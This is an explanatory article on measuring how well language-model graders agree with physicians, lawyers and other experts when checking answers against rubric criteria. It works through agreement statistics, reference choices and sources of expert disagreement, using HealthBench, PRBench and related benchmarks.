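# Agreement between language-model graders and domain experts on rubric criteria

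## How a model grades a criterion and how agreement is measured

Language models now write long answers to medical, legal, financial and research questions, which usually have no answer key. A common way to score these answers is with a rubric: a list of criteria, usually weighted, that an expert writes for one task. Each criterion is a statement that an answer either meets or doesn't. Having experts check every answer against every criterion is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model, the grader, do it. The grader's decision on one criterion for one answer is called a verdict, and is either "met" or "not met".

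The scores are only as good as these verdicts, so researchers test the grader itself, which is called a meta-evaluation. They take a set of answers and criteria, collect verdicts from a reference (often physicians or lawyers), and count how often the grader's verdicts match the reference verdicts. The result depends a good deal on how they count and whose verdicts they use as the reference.

### One question and three criteria

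Here is an invented case. A user has taken ibuprofen daily for two weeks for back pain, has noticed black stools, and asks for a gentler painkiller. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and black stools are a sign of that. A physician writes three criteria:

- Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen and to see a doctor the same day. (+7 points)
- Mentions warning signs that call for an ambulance, such as vomiting blood or fainting. (+3)
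- Suggests another anti-inflammatory painkiller as a replacement. (−6)

The last of these is a negative criterion, which describes a fault and carries negative points. Suppose a model answers that the user should stop the ibuprofen, see a doctor today, call an ambulance if they become short of breath, and take paracetamol for the pain in the meantime.

Several studies grade such answers with the procedure from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics that OpenAI released in 2025. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reprint the grader's full prompt in *HealthBench-Psych*, a mental-health subset of that benchmark. Each call to the grader contains the conversation, ending with the answer, and a single criterion, so our three criteria take three calls. The grader returns an explanation and a true-or-false value for whether the answer meets the criterion.

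*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, uses a separate call for each criterion because a model that judges several qualities together tends to blur them, and a good impression of one can influence its judgment of the next. By contrast, the prompt printed in *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from online medical consultations, gives the grader the whole rubric and instructs it to return a list of verdicts. The grader's explanations help a person audit a verdict, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that they are rationalizations after the fact and no substitute for human review.

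The HealthBench prompt has rules for each kind of criterion in the example.

The ibuprofen criterion is compound because it has two requirements. Under the HealthBench rule, the grader may return "met" only if the answer satisfies every part, so an answer that sent the user to a doctor but didn't mention stopping the ibuprofen would earn none of the seven points. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) found bundled requirements in 25.8% of LiveMedBench's criteria. About a third of these bundles require all of their parts, as ours does, and the rest require at least one. Of all the criteria, 58.9% contain an "and" or an "or", so a grader often has to work out whether the word joins two requirements or just two nouns.

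By contrast, if a criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer doesn't have to give all the listed examples. The prompt's example is a criterion about the side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". An answer that mentions only cramps still meets it. In our case, shortness of breath isn't on the physician's list, but it is a warning sign, so the verdict is "met".

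Negative criteria need a rule because "met" sounds like praise. The prompt tells the grader to report whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good. For example, a concise answer does not meet "Is overly verbose". *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, points out that the grader can also see the sign of the points. The later *NPCBench* (2026), on the care of a cancer of the upper throat, is stricter. Its grader may return "met" on a negative criterion only if it can identify specific offending content in the answer or, where the fault is an omission, if the required information is absent. Paracetamol is not an anti-inflammatory painkiller, so the right verdict on our third criterion is "not met".

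### From verdicts to a score

The case score is the number of points for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points:

$$\text{case score} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} w_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. Our answer gets $(7+3)/10 = 1$.

Suppose now that the grader mistakes paracetamol for an anti-inflammatory and returns "met" on the third criterion, where the reference has "not met". This false positive lowers the score to $(7+3-6)/10 = 0.4$. A false positive on a positive criterion adds points the answer didn't earn, but here it deducts six points for a fault the answer doesn't have. False negatives have the opposite effect, withholding earned points on positive criteria and omitting deductions for real faults on negative ones. A grader that returns "met" too readily can therefore lower scores as well as raise them. Its effect depends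 on how many of its errors fall on negative criteria and how much weight those criteria carry, so it can't be determined from the number of false positives alone.

Because the denominator leaves out the negative points, a case score can drop below zero. An answer that only recommended a different anti-inflammatory would score −0.6. HealthBench keeps negative scores when averaging over all cases, then limits the average to between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues apply the limit to each case, so a harmful answer and a useless one both score 0.

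Developers use the same verdicts to compute benchmark scores and to reward models in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that earn more points. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use weighted verdicts as rewards to train models, then report the models' scores on HealthBench.

### Three measures on one table

Take 100 verdicts from a grader and 100 from a reference on the same answers and criteria:

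| | Reference: met | Reference: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: met** | 65 | 10 (false positives) |
| **Grader: not met** | 10 (false negatives) | 15 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that coincide. Write $TP$ for the 65 that both call "met", $TN$ for the 15 that both call "not met", and $FP$ and $FN$ for the two kinds of error:

$$p_o = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN} = \frac{65+15}{100} = 80\%$$

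That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the reference has "met" in 75 of the 100 cases. A program that ignored the answers and always returned "met" would agree with the reference 75% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "met" but scattered the verdicts at random. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of model graders with human annotators, writes it in the standard form:

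$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the table, both sides return "met" 75% of the time. By chance they would agree on "met" in $0.75 \times 0.75$ of cases and on "not met" in $0.25 \times 0.25$, so $p_e = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625$. Kappa is then $(0.80 - 0.625)/(1 - 0.625) = 0.47$, which means the grader's agreement is a bit less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For the program that always returns "met", chance agreement and actual agreement are both 0.75, so kappa is 0.

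Macro F1, or balanced F1, approaches the problem from a different side. It computes an F1 score for each verdict separately and averages the two, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the commoner one:

$$F1_{\text{met}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{130}{150} = 0.87$$

$$F1_{\text{not met}} = \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN + FP + FN} = \frac{30}{50} = 0.60$$

$$\text{macro } F1 = \frac{0.87 + 0.60}{2} = 0.73$$

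The two F1 scores show that this grader is much weaker on "not met", which the other measures don't show. The grader made ten errors of each kind, and these lower the "not met" score more because there are only 15 correct "not met" verdicts, compared with 65 correct "met" verdicts.

| Measure | Grader in the table | Always "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0 |
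| Macro F1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

A grader that provides no information can still score well above zero on macro F1. Here, always answering "met" gets 0.43, and a coin toss would get about 0.47. A macro F1 of 0.73 is therefore less impressive than it would be on a scale where 0 meant no information, and it can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.47.

The constant grader is a problem on real data. In *MAM-AI*, a paper on an offline medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, Ren (2026) tested five graders and an "always met" baseline on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts with physician labels. The table shows the baseline and three of the five graders. The first three columns of figures are Ren's and cover the criteria on which the physicians agreed with each other. The macro F1 values are calculated from those columns.

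| Grader | Raw agreement | Agreement where physicians had "met" | Agreement where physicians had "not met" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| gpt-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

By raw agreement, the rule that ignores the answer scores higher than both gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5. Macro F1 correctly ranks that rule last, but it still favors Llama-4 Maverick, which passed more than half of the criteria that physicians had marked "not met". Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its overall rate of "met" was closest to the physicians' and partly because it could run on local hardware. Someone who mainly wanted to catch bad answers might have picked gpt-5. No single number is enough to choose a grader, and it helps a great deal when a study reports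 the two rates separately.

Kappa, too, can mislead when one verdict is very common. If two raters both approve nearly everything, the agreement expected by chance is already close to 100%, so a few disagreements can bring kappa down to near zero. In Hisada and colleagues' study, pairs of physicians who reviewed the wording of the criteria (a different task from grading answers) agreed on 93.7% of them, yet kappa was near zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same pattern among model graders, with high raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement at or below zero, and recommends publishing both figures.

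Some researchers instead use Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to kappa that stays stable when one verdict dominates. Flathers and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both use it for their clinicians' judgments of the benchmark material. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' rates of "met". It is 0.68 for both the table of 100 verdicts and the program that always returns "met". AC1 can therefore fail to distinguish a grader that reads the answers from one that doesn't. This matters a lot when testing a grader, though it may not when deciding whether two physicians broadly agree.

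### What the grader is compared with

All of these formulas take the reference as given. But "reference" can mean four different things, and a grader can agree closely with one and poorly with another.

The simplest reference is one expert, but agreement with it shows only how closely the grader's decisions match that particular doctor's. Doctors differ, so a disagreement may be the grader's mistake, the doctor's mistake or a reasonable difference of opinion. To depend less on one person, Yan and colleagues scored their grader against each of two physicians on 292 criteria from 50 cases and averaged the results. The grader's macro F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for the two physicians against each other. These scores can be compared fairly because the reference is a single physician in both cases.

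When more than one expert grades a criterion, researchers can compare the grader with the majority verdict, which partly cancels out individual experts' mistakes. But two experts form a majority only when they agree, so contested criteria tend to drop out. This can also inflate the experts' measured agreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared each physician in a HealthBench sample with the remaining physicians on the same item. All 356 items with two physicians were unanimous, so the 712 comparisons they supplied, out of 838 in total, were all agreements. The automated graders scored 3.2 to 14.3 points below the physicians, but only the automated graders could get those 356 items wrong.

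An adjudicated reference keeps the contested criteria. Experts give verdicts independently, and then someone reviews and settles the disagreements. Agreement with this reference shows whether the grader reaches the verdict that experts reach after review, which is probably closest to what people mean by a "correct" verdict. Hisada and colleagues built such a reference with 997 verdicts. Their best grader, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, reached a macro F1 of 0.851 against it. All nine graders tested scored above 0.756, the macro F1 between pairs of physicians before adjudication (75.6% raw agreement, kappa 0.51).

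The graders may not outperform physicians, because the two figures use different references. The grader was compared with the adjudicated verdicts, while each physician was compared with another physician's initial verdicts. Hisada and colleagues also report that, against the adjudicated reference, the first physicians scored 0.858 and the second 0.898, both slightly better than the best grader. This comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the reference. Still, the best grader appears to have come close to a single physician, and the claim that it surpassed one depends on comparing figures with different references.

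The fourth kind of reference uses the verdicts of one or more other models, usually stronger ones, instead of experts' verdicts. This is cheap and useful for some purposes, such as checking whether a small grader can stand in for an expensive one, but it can't show that either is right. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two model graders on criteria for AI-written research reports and found 78.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.53. Those numbers are almost the same as the ones for Hisada and colleagues' pairs of physicians, but they don't measure agreement with physicians or any other experts. Models can agree because they misread a criterion in the same way. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made model graders agree more with each other, but not with people.

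## HealthBench: a model grader compared with 186 physicians

Much of the later work on rubric graders copies a meta-evaluation that OpenAI ran on HealthBench in 2025. Physicians and GPT-4.1 graded the same model answers, and OpenAI compared their verdicts.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed the physicians' data, which contains 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one criterion. In 94.1% of cases two physicians gave a verdict, and in the rest three to five did. The physicians judged the criterion met in 77.0% of verdicts and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

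All of these cases use just 34 of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, a total reported in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with a similar design. The 34 are "consensus" criteria, which cover general behaviors that physicians had agreed were important and which recur across many conversations. Most of a HealthBench score comes from criteria written for one conversation, and a grader may do better or worse on those.

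GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. The physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. Borgohain and Mariathas say the grader agrees with physicians roughly as well as physicians agree with each other, and people usually cite the result this way.

Graders newer than GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, haven't clearly done better on these labels. Hisada and colleagues ran English-language graders on 52 conversations that overlap with the physician-labeled set. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested a panel of five newer models on 799 of the cases. The panel scored 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt and about 0.68 with a plainer one. These results show that 0.709 wasn't an unusually low score, but they don't show that graders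 have become worse, because both studies used samples that differed from OpenAI's.

Other researchers reuse the labels to choose a grader. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), the dataset paper behind Ren's midwifery assistant, packages 6,853 of the cases for this purpose. It warns that the prompts are the same as those in HealthBench's consensus track, so anyone who uses these labels to pick a grader and then scores models on that track is using the same prompts twice.

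### How 77.5% agreement becomes a macro F1 of 0.68

Physicians agree on 77.5% of cases, which looks much better than a macro F1 between 0.57 and 0.73. Most of the gap between the two measures comes from the share of "met" verdicts.

Take two physicians who are equally lenient, each returning "met" 77% of the time, and who disagree on 22.5% of cases. Out of 100 cases, their verdicts look like this:

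| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: met** | 65.75 | 11.25 |
| **Physician A: not met** | 11.25 | 11.75 |

The F1 for "met" is $131.5/154 = 0.85$. The F1 for "not met" is only $23.5/46 = 0.51$, because the physicians have fewer than 12 shared "not met" verdicts and 22.5 disagreements. The macro F1 is 0.68. Chance agreement is $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 0.646$, which gives a kappa of 0.36.

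More generally, if both physicians return "met" at rate $p$ and disagree on a share $d$ of cases, then

$$\text{macro } F1 = 1 - \frac{d}{4p(1-p)}, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

Equal leniency is less of an assumption than it seems. Hisada and colleagues explain that the HealthBench method counts every pair of physicians twice, with each physician serving once as the reference. Both sides of the pooled comparison therefore have the same rate of "met", however much individual physicians differ in leniency.

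Here is what the formulas give for a fixed disagreement rate of 22.5%:

| Share of "met" | Raw agreement | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 65% | 77.5% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 77% | 77.5% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 85% | 77.5% | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The formula also comes close to the reported spread between themes. Borgohain and Mariathas divide the cases into seven themes, with disagreement ranging from 19.2% (hedging) to 30.0% (context seeking). If the share of "met" were 77% in every theme, the formula would give macro F1 scores of 0.73 for hedging and 0.58 for context seeking, almost exactly the ends of the reported range. The real shares presumably vary by theme, so the match may be partly luck.

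Macro F1 scores can't be compared across datasets unless the shares of "met" verdicts are similar. In Hisada and colleagues' Japanese data, 48.2% of the adjudicated verdicts are "met". Pairs of physicians there agreed on 75.6% of criteria, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians, yet their macro F1 was 0.756, compared with 0.68 in HealthBench, and their kappa was 0.51. In ClinConsensus, two groups of Chinese physicians returned "met" 51.0% and 54.3% of the time, and the groups' average macro F1 was 0.772. By the formula, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%, the same as in HealthBench, though a reader who saw only the macro F1 scores would probably conclude that the Chinese physicians agreed more often.

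In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing graders by balanced accuracy instead of macro F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the grader returns "met" when the reference does, and how often it returns "not met" when the reference does. Each rate is calculated from only one kind of reference verdict, so it doesn't depend on the mix of verdicts. In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 answers violate a policy. One grader catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the clean answers, while a more lenient grader catches 57% and clears 92%. The lenient grader scores higher on macro F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

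The same reversal appears in Ren's published figures for cases on which physicians agreed. Llama-4 Maverick ranked ahead of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5 on macro F1 but behind both on balanced accuracy, where it scored 0.70 and they each scored 0.76.

Collot and colleagues' reason for caring about this is that errors shrink the differences between the models under test. If a grader returns "met" on a share $a$ of the criteria an answer really meets and on a share $b$ of those it doesn't, then a true difference of $\Delta x$ between two models appears as

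$$\Delta y = (a - b)\,\Delta x$$

At Ren's rates, a true gap of 10 percentage points in criteria met would appear as 5.2 points when gpt-oss-120b or gpt-5 is the grader and 4.1 points when Maverick is. These estimates assume that the reference verdicts are correct, which is doubtful given how often these physicians disagree.

### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

Some physicians might simply be stricter than others, and some criteria might be harder to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much each of these matters. They coded every verdict as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met" and fitted a model with an average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion, and a residual for whatever was left:

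| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The rate of "met" has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across physicians and about 17 across criteria, so physicians' general strictness accounts for very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

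The residual, 81.8% of the variation, includes more than disagreement because the model has no term for the individual answer. If one answer advises calling an ambulance and another doesn't, both physicians will notice, but the difference between the answers is still counted in the residual. The residual would be large even if the physicians agreed perfectly. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as two kinds of noise, which overlooks the differences between answers.

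The agreement figures allow a rough correction to the 81.8%. When two raters have the same rate of "met", kappa equals the correlation between their verdicts, so a kappa of 0.36 means that two physicians judging the same case share about 36% of the variance. The criterion accounts for 16 of those percentage points, which leaves about 20 for real differences between answers. Disagreement unrelated to general strictness accounts for about 60% of the total variance, which is still the largest part but well below 81.8%.

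The remaining disagreement could arise because physicians hold different stable views, for example on how much detail about warning signs is enough, or because the same physician may grade the same case differently on different days. The data can't distinguish these causes because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians who grade chatbot answers are similarly inconsistent, better rubrics would leave much of the disagreement in place, but averaging over more verdicts would help.

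Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases physicians will disagree on. The criterion being graded explains 15.8% of the variance in whether physicians pass an answer, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether they disagree about it.

The wording of the criteria has a small effect. Three language models classified criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a judgment about what is appropriate). Criteria with more normative content produced more disagreement, but wording, criterion length and answer length together explained only about 1.2% of the variation. The classification was also not very reliable, since the three models agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.43). *Agreement Without Alignment* gives some experimental support for the view that wording isn't the main problem. After a model rewrote the five HealthBench criteria on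 which the graders disagreed most, the graders did not agree with the physicians any more than before. Their macro F1 fell by 0.023, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

Physicians disagreed more often about borderline answers. They split on 38.5% of cases where the answer had a pass rate below one half, but on only 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since the pass rate and the disagreement are calculated from the same verdicts, and nearly unanimous verdicts leave little room for disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated the pass rate without the case in question, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation.

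The most interesting result concerns uncertainty. Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations according to whether the uncertainty was reducible, because the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, or irreducible, because medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
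|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of disagreement, $0.28/0.72$, by the odds when there is no uncertainty, $0.132/0.868$. Its 95% interval is 2.13 to 3.06. For irreducible uncertainty the interval is 0.82 to 1.25, so the data are compatible with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

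Physicians can agree on how to grade an answer even when the medicine is uncertain. Two physicians who both know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can agree that an answer should say so. They disagree when the user hasn't given details such as an age or a list of medicines, because they then have to decide how much the answer should have asked about and how much it could reasonably assume.

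Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling such gaps to reduce disagreement. This might work, but they did not test it by adding the missing details and asking physicians to grade again. Conversations with missing information may also differ in other ways. For example, they may more often have criteria about asking for context, the group with the highest disagreement. The uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation, so even filling every gap would probably leave most of the disagreement.

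### From agreeing like a physician to grading like one

When a grader agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other, researchers often conclude that it can do a physician's job. Some use this comparison as a formal test for accepting a grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians grade 159 answers and used their majority verdicts as the reference. It counted the grader as acceptable if its macro F1 was no lower than the reviewers' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included the reviewers' mean. A small sample gives a wide interval, so a grader can meet the second criterion because there is too little data to tell it apart from the physicians.

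Even with plenty of data, two graders can have the same average score and make very different mistakes. In ClinConsensus, which has 82,500 verdicts, GPT-5.1 averaged a macro F1 of 0.759 against the two groups of physicians, close to the 0.772 between the groups. But it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The benchmark weights all criteria equally and has no negative ones, so on these answers GPT-5.1 would give an average share of criteria met 14 to 17 percentage points lower than the physicians' verdicts would. Zheng and colleagues knew this and chose GPT-5.1 as their main grader partly because they wanted a conservative estimate.

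Balanced accuracy doesn't remove the problem either. In Ren's data, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5 tie on it, even though gpt-5 is much stricter.

A consistent bias toward strictness or leniency also does more harm in a model grader than in a physician. HealthBench's 186 physicians vary in strictness, with a typical deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the strict and lenient ones partly cancel out. A benchmark usually has only one grader, so no other grader offsets its bias. Over all 6,853 of Ren's cases, gpt-5's rate of "met" was nearly 19 points below the physicians', almost three times their typical deviation, which would make it an outlier among them. If the bias also varies with the answer, for instance because a grader favors its own answers, it can change rankings as well as scores.

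Overall comparisons between graders can miss all of this, so failing to find a difference in macro F1 gives little reason to think that the graders are interchangeable. The maintainers of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, tried three graders on the physician labels and found no statistically significant difference, so they kept gpt-4o-mini as the default even though they considered it outdated.

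#### How much of the shortfall is the physicians' fault

Borgohain and Mariathas defend the grader on different grounds. They think the 0.709 probably reflects disagreement among physicians, which limits how high any grader can score, rather than a weakness of GPT-4.1. No grader can match two physicians who give opposite verdicts.

There is certainly a cap, but it's higher than the physicians' agreement with each other. Suppose that each case has a correct verdict and that every physician independently finds it with probability $r$. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

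$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 = 0.775 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.87$$

A perfect grader would then match an individual physician 87% of the time, while the physicians match each other 77.5% of the time. In macro F1, the perfect grader would score about 0.78 and a physician about 0.68, with GPT-4.1 between them at 0.709. *TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, uses the same kind of model to correct its figures. From a raw agreement of 60.3% between model and annotators, it estimates 68.9% agreement with the correct labels.

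So a model grader could score higher than the physicians' level of agreement with each other. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, also rejects the assumption that human agreement is the upper limit for an automated evaluator.

Physicians' mistakes can also distort the measures meant to be fair to the rarer verdict. Under the rough model's assumptions, the perfect grader would match 98% of the physicians' "met" verdicts but only 51% of their "not met" verdicts. "Not met" verdicts are rare, so the same rate of mistakes makes up a much larger share of them. Low agreement on "not met" could therefore mean that a grader is too lenient or that many of the physicians' "not met" verdicts are wrong.

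Looking only at cases where the physicians agreed is a better way to test whether the cap explains the graders' errors. In the rough model, two physicians who agree are both wrong only about 2% of the time, so a good grader should match them on nearly all such cases. Ren's five graders matched them on 71.8% to 88.7%. *Agreement Without Alignment* also left out ties, which removes most contested cases, and its panel still scored between 0.62 and 0.69 in macro F1. Those scores look worse than they should because "met" is even more common once the ties are gone. Ren's raw agreement figures don't have this problem, and even the grader with the highest agreement contradicted the physicians on more than a tenth of the cases where they agreed.

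This is evidence against the general claim that graders look imperfect mainly because physicians disagree. It doesn't show how much of GPT-4.1's shortfall came from the cap, since GPT-4.1 wasn't among Ren's graders. The rough model could be wrong about the 2%, for example if physicians tend to make the same mistakes, but they would have to share a great many mistakes to close the gap.

#### Testing the replacement directly

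*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) observed that researchers had no standard procedure for deciding whether a model could replace a human annotator, and proposed one. It requires the same annotators to label every item, so it cannot be applied to HealthBench. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa.

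The model passes only if the data rule out, at the 5% level, a loss of agreement larger than a tenth of the disagreement among humans. Having too little data therefore makes the model less likely to pass, rather than more likely. If alpha among HealthBench's physicians is near their kappa of 0.36, their disagreement is 0.64 and the permitted loss is 0.064, so agreement in the mixed panel would have to stay above about 0.30.

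Only about 1,700 HealthBench cases (5.9%) have the three or more physician verdicts that even this test requires. That may well be enough, since Omar and colleagues found that around 100 items often suffice, though yes-or-no labels need more. However, those cases may not resemble the rest of HealthBench.

Omar and colleagues tested models on 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The results varied mostly by task, so a pass on one kind of question is weak evidence about another. On one image dataset with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

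That is good evidence that agreement can stand in for accuracy when the correct labels are clear and people rarely get them wrong, as in that dataset, where the average human was right 94% of the time. Physicians who disagree on more than a fifth of cases are a much less reliable guide, and a model that passes has only matched a typical member of the group it was tested against. Omar and colleagues also note that no test based on human labels can expose a bias the humans share with the model. If physicians and graders both gave credit to confident, well-organized answers that contained the same subtle error, their agreement would go up. Finding the error would require checking the answers against something else, such as a clinical guideline or what happened to the patient.

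## PRBench: graders compared with lawyers and finance professionals

In November 2025, six months after HealthBench, researchers at the data company Scale AI applied the same approach to law and finance. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), they recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. In one task, a lawyer asks how to defend a client who faces a felony wiretapping charge in New Hampshire for filming a police officer.

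To choose a grader, PRBench had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 101 of its tasks. Two experts and three candidate graders then decided whether each answer met each criterion.

| Compared with the experts | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |
| The other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |

Each grader's figures average its agreement with each of the two experts, and the last row shows how well the experts agreed with each other. The comparison is fair because every row measures agreement with one expert at a time. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. They chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

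PRBench gives no confidence intervals. If the 101 tasks had the benchmark's average of 17.6 criteria, each pair of raters can be compared on about 3,550 verdicts, and each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.03. The margin could be larger because verdicts on the same answer aren't independent. The differences between the experts and the two better graders are well within that margin.

There is also something odd about the experts' row. By kappa the experts are slightly behind the two better graders, but by macro F1 they are slightly ahead. The macro F1 formula from the HealthBench section still holds for two raters who differ in leniency, if $p$ is the average of their rates of "met". But if those rates differ by $2\delta$, kappa becomes

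$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p) + 2\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is again the share of verdicts on which they disagree. It follows that macro F1 can never be higher than $(1+\kappa)/2$. All three graders are at or just below this limit. For the experts the limit is 0.795, but the reported score is 0.813. Averaging over tasks wouldn't explain this, because the limit applies to averages too. Perhaps one of the two figures uses a different definition or a different set of verdicts. If the kappa is right, both graders did marginally better than the experts, and if the macro F1 is right, they did marginally worse. "About as well" is still a reasonable summary.

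The result is also a year old, and the two models that wrote the answers now have successors. Agreement may be lower on better answers. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two model graders on reports from three AI research systems, the graders' kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. The reference was another model, so this is only weak evidence of how graders would compare with experts.

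The table doesn't show whether the graders were too strict or too lenient. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was too lenient in a different legal test, accepting legal concepts that resembled the required one but weren't the same. The two lawyers in that test agreed closely with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87.

### A valid criterion and a correct verdict

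Akyürek and colleagues also report 93.9% agreement between experts. This is the share of criteria that experts who hadn't written the task approved as well constructed, accurate and relevant. They didn't grade any answers, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on grading. A reviewer who approved every criterion would have produced a figure of 100%.

Experts who approve of a criterion can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. In the wiretapping task, an answer earns ten points if it cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* as the prevailing law in the First Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New Hampshire. Two lawyers could both approve of this criterion but disagree about whether an answer that mentions the case in passing earns the points.

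They can also agree on whether an answer meets a criterion but disagree on whether the criterion is a good one. For example, the same rubric deducts points if the answer mentions *State v. Gerring*. Almost anyone can check whether the name appears, including lawyers who think mentioning the case is sensible.

Even if experts agree on both, the total score may not rank answers well. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality on 30 legal tasks. Practicing lawyers scored some pieces with expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the paired comparisons and 0.150 for the rubrics. Paired comparisons also matched the intended order better than rubrics when models did the grading.

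This test assumes the prompts produced real differences in quality. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience thought the differences were realistic, but the prompts may have changed things the rubrics weren't meant to measure. Still, a correlation of 0.150 is poor for rubrics that legal experts wrote and other legal experts reviewed.

The weights can also be wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 made this judgment by playing a panel of five different specialists, so the finding is a model's opinion of the experts' weights.

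### Writing criteria that a grader can check

The PRBench experts followed rules for writing criteria, three of which could plausibly raise agreement. Each criterion should test one aspect of the answer, be objective enough that most readers would reach the same verdict, and contain all the information needed to reach it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same rules in *LexRubric* for 12,337 criteria on Chinese legal questions.

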